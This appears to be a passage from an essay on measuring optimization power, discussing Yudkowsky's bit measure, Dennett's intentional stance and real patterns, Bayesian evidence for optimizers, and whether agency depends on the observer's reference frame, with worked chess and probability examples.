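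This suggests an answer to the worry that optimization is subjective. A score based on an observer's expectations describes the observer more than the thing observed, as the entropy of the unopened box does. A score based on a stated replacement avoids this fault. Such a score doesn't cause anything. The robot's arms tidy the room, and a score of 11 bits means that the replacement would need about 2,048 tries, on average, to do as well.

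That prediction is testable, but much less useful than the predictions we can make with entropy. A single law covers the entropies of gases, crystals and engines, and we can use those entropies to predict how much work we will get. There is no comparable law for bits of optimization.

### When to speak of goals

Yudkowsky accepted from the start that whether to call something an optimizer depends on what the observer can predict. He ruled out talk of goals where a better description is available. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he also wrote that a description in terms of goals is likely to be the best one when we can disturb a system in ways that make its intermediate steps unpredictable to us but leave its final result predictable. He called this an "epistemic criterion" too.

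The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Yudkowsky's test for adopting it is whether mentioning goals shortens the description of what happens, which it doesn't for a coin that always lands heads.

By contrast, stating a chess player's goal can shorten a report of her results. Suppose we announce before each of 100 games whether the prize will go to the winner or the loser, choosing at random each time. She plays accordingly and gets the prize 95 times. She wins about half her games, so reporting the results one by one takes 100 bits, and saying that she usually wins doesn't shorten the report. But if we say that she wants the prize and gets it 95 percent of the time, we need only about 29 more bits to identify the exceptions. If it takes 20 bits to state her goal and success rate, the whole report takes 49 bits. Yudkowsky called this kind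 of gain an "epistemic profit". With these figures, the report that includes her goal becomes shorter after about 28 games.

"The result matches the announcement" describes these 100 games just as briefly, without mentioning wanting anything. But suppose we then offer prizes for other things, such as drawing a game, winning at draughts or finding our lost keys. The coin will keep landing heads whatever we offer. For her, the mechanical description needs another clause each time, while "she wants the prize" already covers all of these.

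### Improbable results as evidence

Yudkowsky also claimed that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer. The commenter who objected with the example of optimizers that always achieve at least 100 bits thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake as people who rely on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance is at work. The bits in Yudkowsky's formula come from a probability of this kind, since they count every outcome at least as good as the actual one.

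The commenter proposed a fix: divide the probability of the event that happened if there is an optimizer by its probability if there isn't. This ratio measures how strongly the event favours an optimizer. In the commenter's example, an optimizer would never produce a 10-bit result, so the ratio is zero and such a result rules out an optimizer.

The ratio is less extreme for other optimizers. Suppose we suspect one that is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits, and that the baseline divides outcomes finely enough for any score to be possible:

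| Score | Probability by chance | Probability with the optimizer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 bits | 1 in 64 | 1 in 100 | 0.64 |
| 10 to 11 bits | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 20 to 21 bits | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 100 | 21,000 |

A score of 5 bits is slight evidence against the presence of this optimizer, though it sounds mildly impressive. If we initially put the chance of an optimizer at 1 in 1,000, a score of 10 bits should raise it to about 2 percent and a score of 20 bits to about 95 percent. As the commenter acknowledged, Yudkowsky's claim is therefore roughly right if we think an optimizer is about as likely to achieve one score as another.

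With this repair, detecting an optimizer requires more information than measuring one. We need only an ordering and a baseline to calculate the bits, but to decide whether they are evidence of an optimizer, we also need to know what sort of optimizer there might be and how well it would do. So two people who agree that a result measures 10 bits can reasonably disagree about whether anything produced it on purpose.

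### Patterns nobody has noticed

If we ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps us predict its behavior, are the goals really there? In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked this about beliefs. He looked for a position between the view that beliefs are definite structures in the brain and the view that they exist only in an observer's interpretation.

Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which takes about 90 bits for the list. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars doesn't shorten the message. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if there is a description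 shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

A more efficient description can exist before anyone has thought of it. Suppose a quarter of the dots are wrong. Listing the 225 exceptions one at a time would take about 2,250 bits, so someone who knew only that method would think the bars were no use for describing the picture. But a more efficient code could identify the same exceptions in about 730 bits. Dennett also noted that if we rewrote a noisy version of the picture as a string of digits and letters, we probably wouldn't notice the bars, though creatures with different senses might. He wrote that the patterns "would be there all along, but just invisible to us".

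He applied the same idea to chess. He thought taking the intentional stance towards a player usually lets you rule out about 90 percent of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves and the player always chooses one of the remaining three, this saves 3.3 bits per move, or about 133 bits over 40 moves. If the player is a program and you have a copy of its code, you can predict every move and save all 196 bits needed to record them. The program then loses its Vingean agency from your point of view. But the pattern that saves 133 bits is still there, just as a noisy picture still has its bars after you receive an exact copy.

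Manolo Martínez and a co-author develop Dennett's idea using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. In the chess example, whether the player's goal shortens the description of the game depends on what else is given. The goal shortens it if only the rules of chess are given, but not if the program's code is given too. Both statements are true for everyone, including people who have never seen the code.

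Philosophers disagree about how realist Dennett's account of patterns is. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, reads Dennett as saying that patterns exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compression. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the account commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter test. To show that a physical system really has a pattern, we should be able to use a short program to interpret the system as having it. This test would exclude the claim that a rock is playing chess if the claim relies on a huge table that pairs each vibration of the rock with a move.

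Dennett's criterion is still too broad to identify optimizers, because knowing that the asteroid "wants" to hit the Earth would also help someone describe where it ends up. Yudkowsky's extra rule excludes the asteroid because its orbit gives a better description that doesn't involve goals. We could apply this rule without an observer by asking whether a better description exists, rather than whether anyone has it.

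But then the answer depends on how many games we want to describe. Suppose the chess program's code is a million bits long. For a single game, describing the program by its goal is much shorter than sending the code. But with the code, each game takes about 63 fewer bits to describe than with the goal, so after about 16,000 games sending the code is shorter overall. It would be odd to say that the program was an optimizer for the first 16,000 games and then stopped being one.

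### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a broader claim. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by optimization. Following earlier work in philosophy and biology, they say that an agent must have four properties, and argue that we can't decide whether a system has any of them without first making a choice:

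| Property | What we have to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | Where the system ends | A stick could be part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings |
| Being the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to consider | A wall falls over, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| A goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
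| Adapting to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule responds to each input, but always in the same way |

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame. A thermostat is an agent relative to some frames but not others. The argument about goals is the most relevant to optimization. Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal, because a goal that values all results equally is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

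Abel and colleagues' argument shows that we have to make these choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. Some may still be better than others. They suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us to predict or explain, though they leave open which principles are defensible. If one frame does predict better, choosing it is no more arbitrary than choosing the theory that best fits the data. We can also do experiments. They point out that a broken thermostat that always gives a setting of 20 degrees might seem to have that as its goal, but we can turn the dial to 18 and see whether it responds.

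The comparison with reference frames in physics is still helpful. If you walk forward through a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30, your speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is a matter of opinion. Anyone who knows how fast the train is moving can convert one into the other, and the same correction of 30 works for everything on board.

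Abel and colleagues don't give rules for converting between their frames, and they leave a precise mathematical definition to later work. For Yudkowsky's measure, the frame consists of an ordering and a baseline, so we can work out what happens when only the baseline changes. To replace a baseline p with another baseline q, we use

q(T) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes x in the target region T. This works as long as p gives every outcome in T some probability. It is an exact rule, but it needs more information than the rule for speeds. We have to know how the two baselines compare for every outcome in the target region, and the correction can be different for each target.

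Suppose, for example, that we compare a chess player with someone who makes random moves and with a typical club player, using invented probabilities:

| Result | Chance for the random player of doing as well | Chance for the club player of doing as well | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 8 | 10 and 3 bits |
| Draw | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2 | 6 and 1 bits |

Changing the baseline from the random player to the club player takes 7 bits off a win but only 5 off a draw. So you can't convert a 10-bit score from the first baseline to the second unless you also know which result it was and how often club players achieve it.

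Some properties of the scores hold under any baseline. With a fixed ordering, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, because its target region lies inside the worse one's. If the same outcomes are possible under two baselines, the same scores are zero and the same scores are infinite under both. If neither baseline gives any outcome more than twice the probability the other does, their scores differ by at most one bit. Comparisons between scores for different goals are less stable. Toby's song, for example, scores lower than a string of identical bits under one baseline and could score higher under another.

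Entropy has a similar conversion rule, since today's physicist can get the later physicist's figure by adding the entropy of mixing. We may have to convert other quantities at the same time. *Of dice and men* (2013) imagines an observer who has good reason to believe that an ordinary die is a tetrahedron. His figure for the die's entropy and the heat flow he expects both differ from ours. But the second law holds in every frame, since it works for whichever variables an experimenter chooses, as long as nobody interferes with the others. Similarly, Newton's laws take the same form in every frame that isn't accelerating, which gives physicists a reason to prefer those frames to one attached to a spinning roundabout.

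No law tells us which baselines to prefer when we measure optimization. If a baseline is supposed to describe what would happen in a room without a robot, we can test it and reject it if it is wrong. But suppose one person compares a chess player with random moves, and another compares the same player with a club player. They can convert each other's scores, but neither has a reason to switch baselines.
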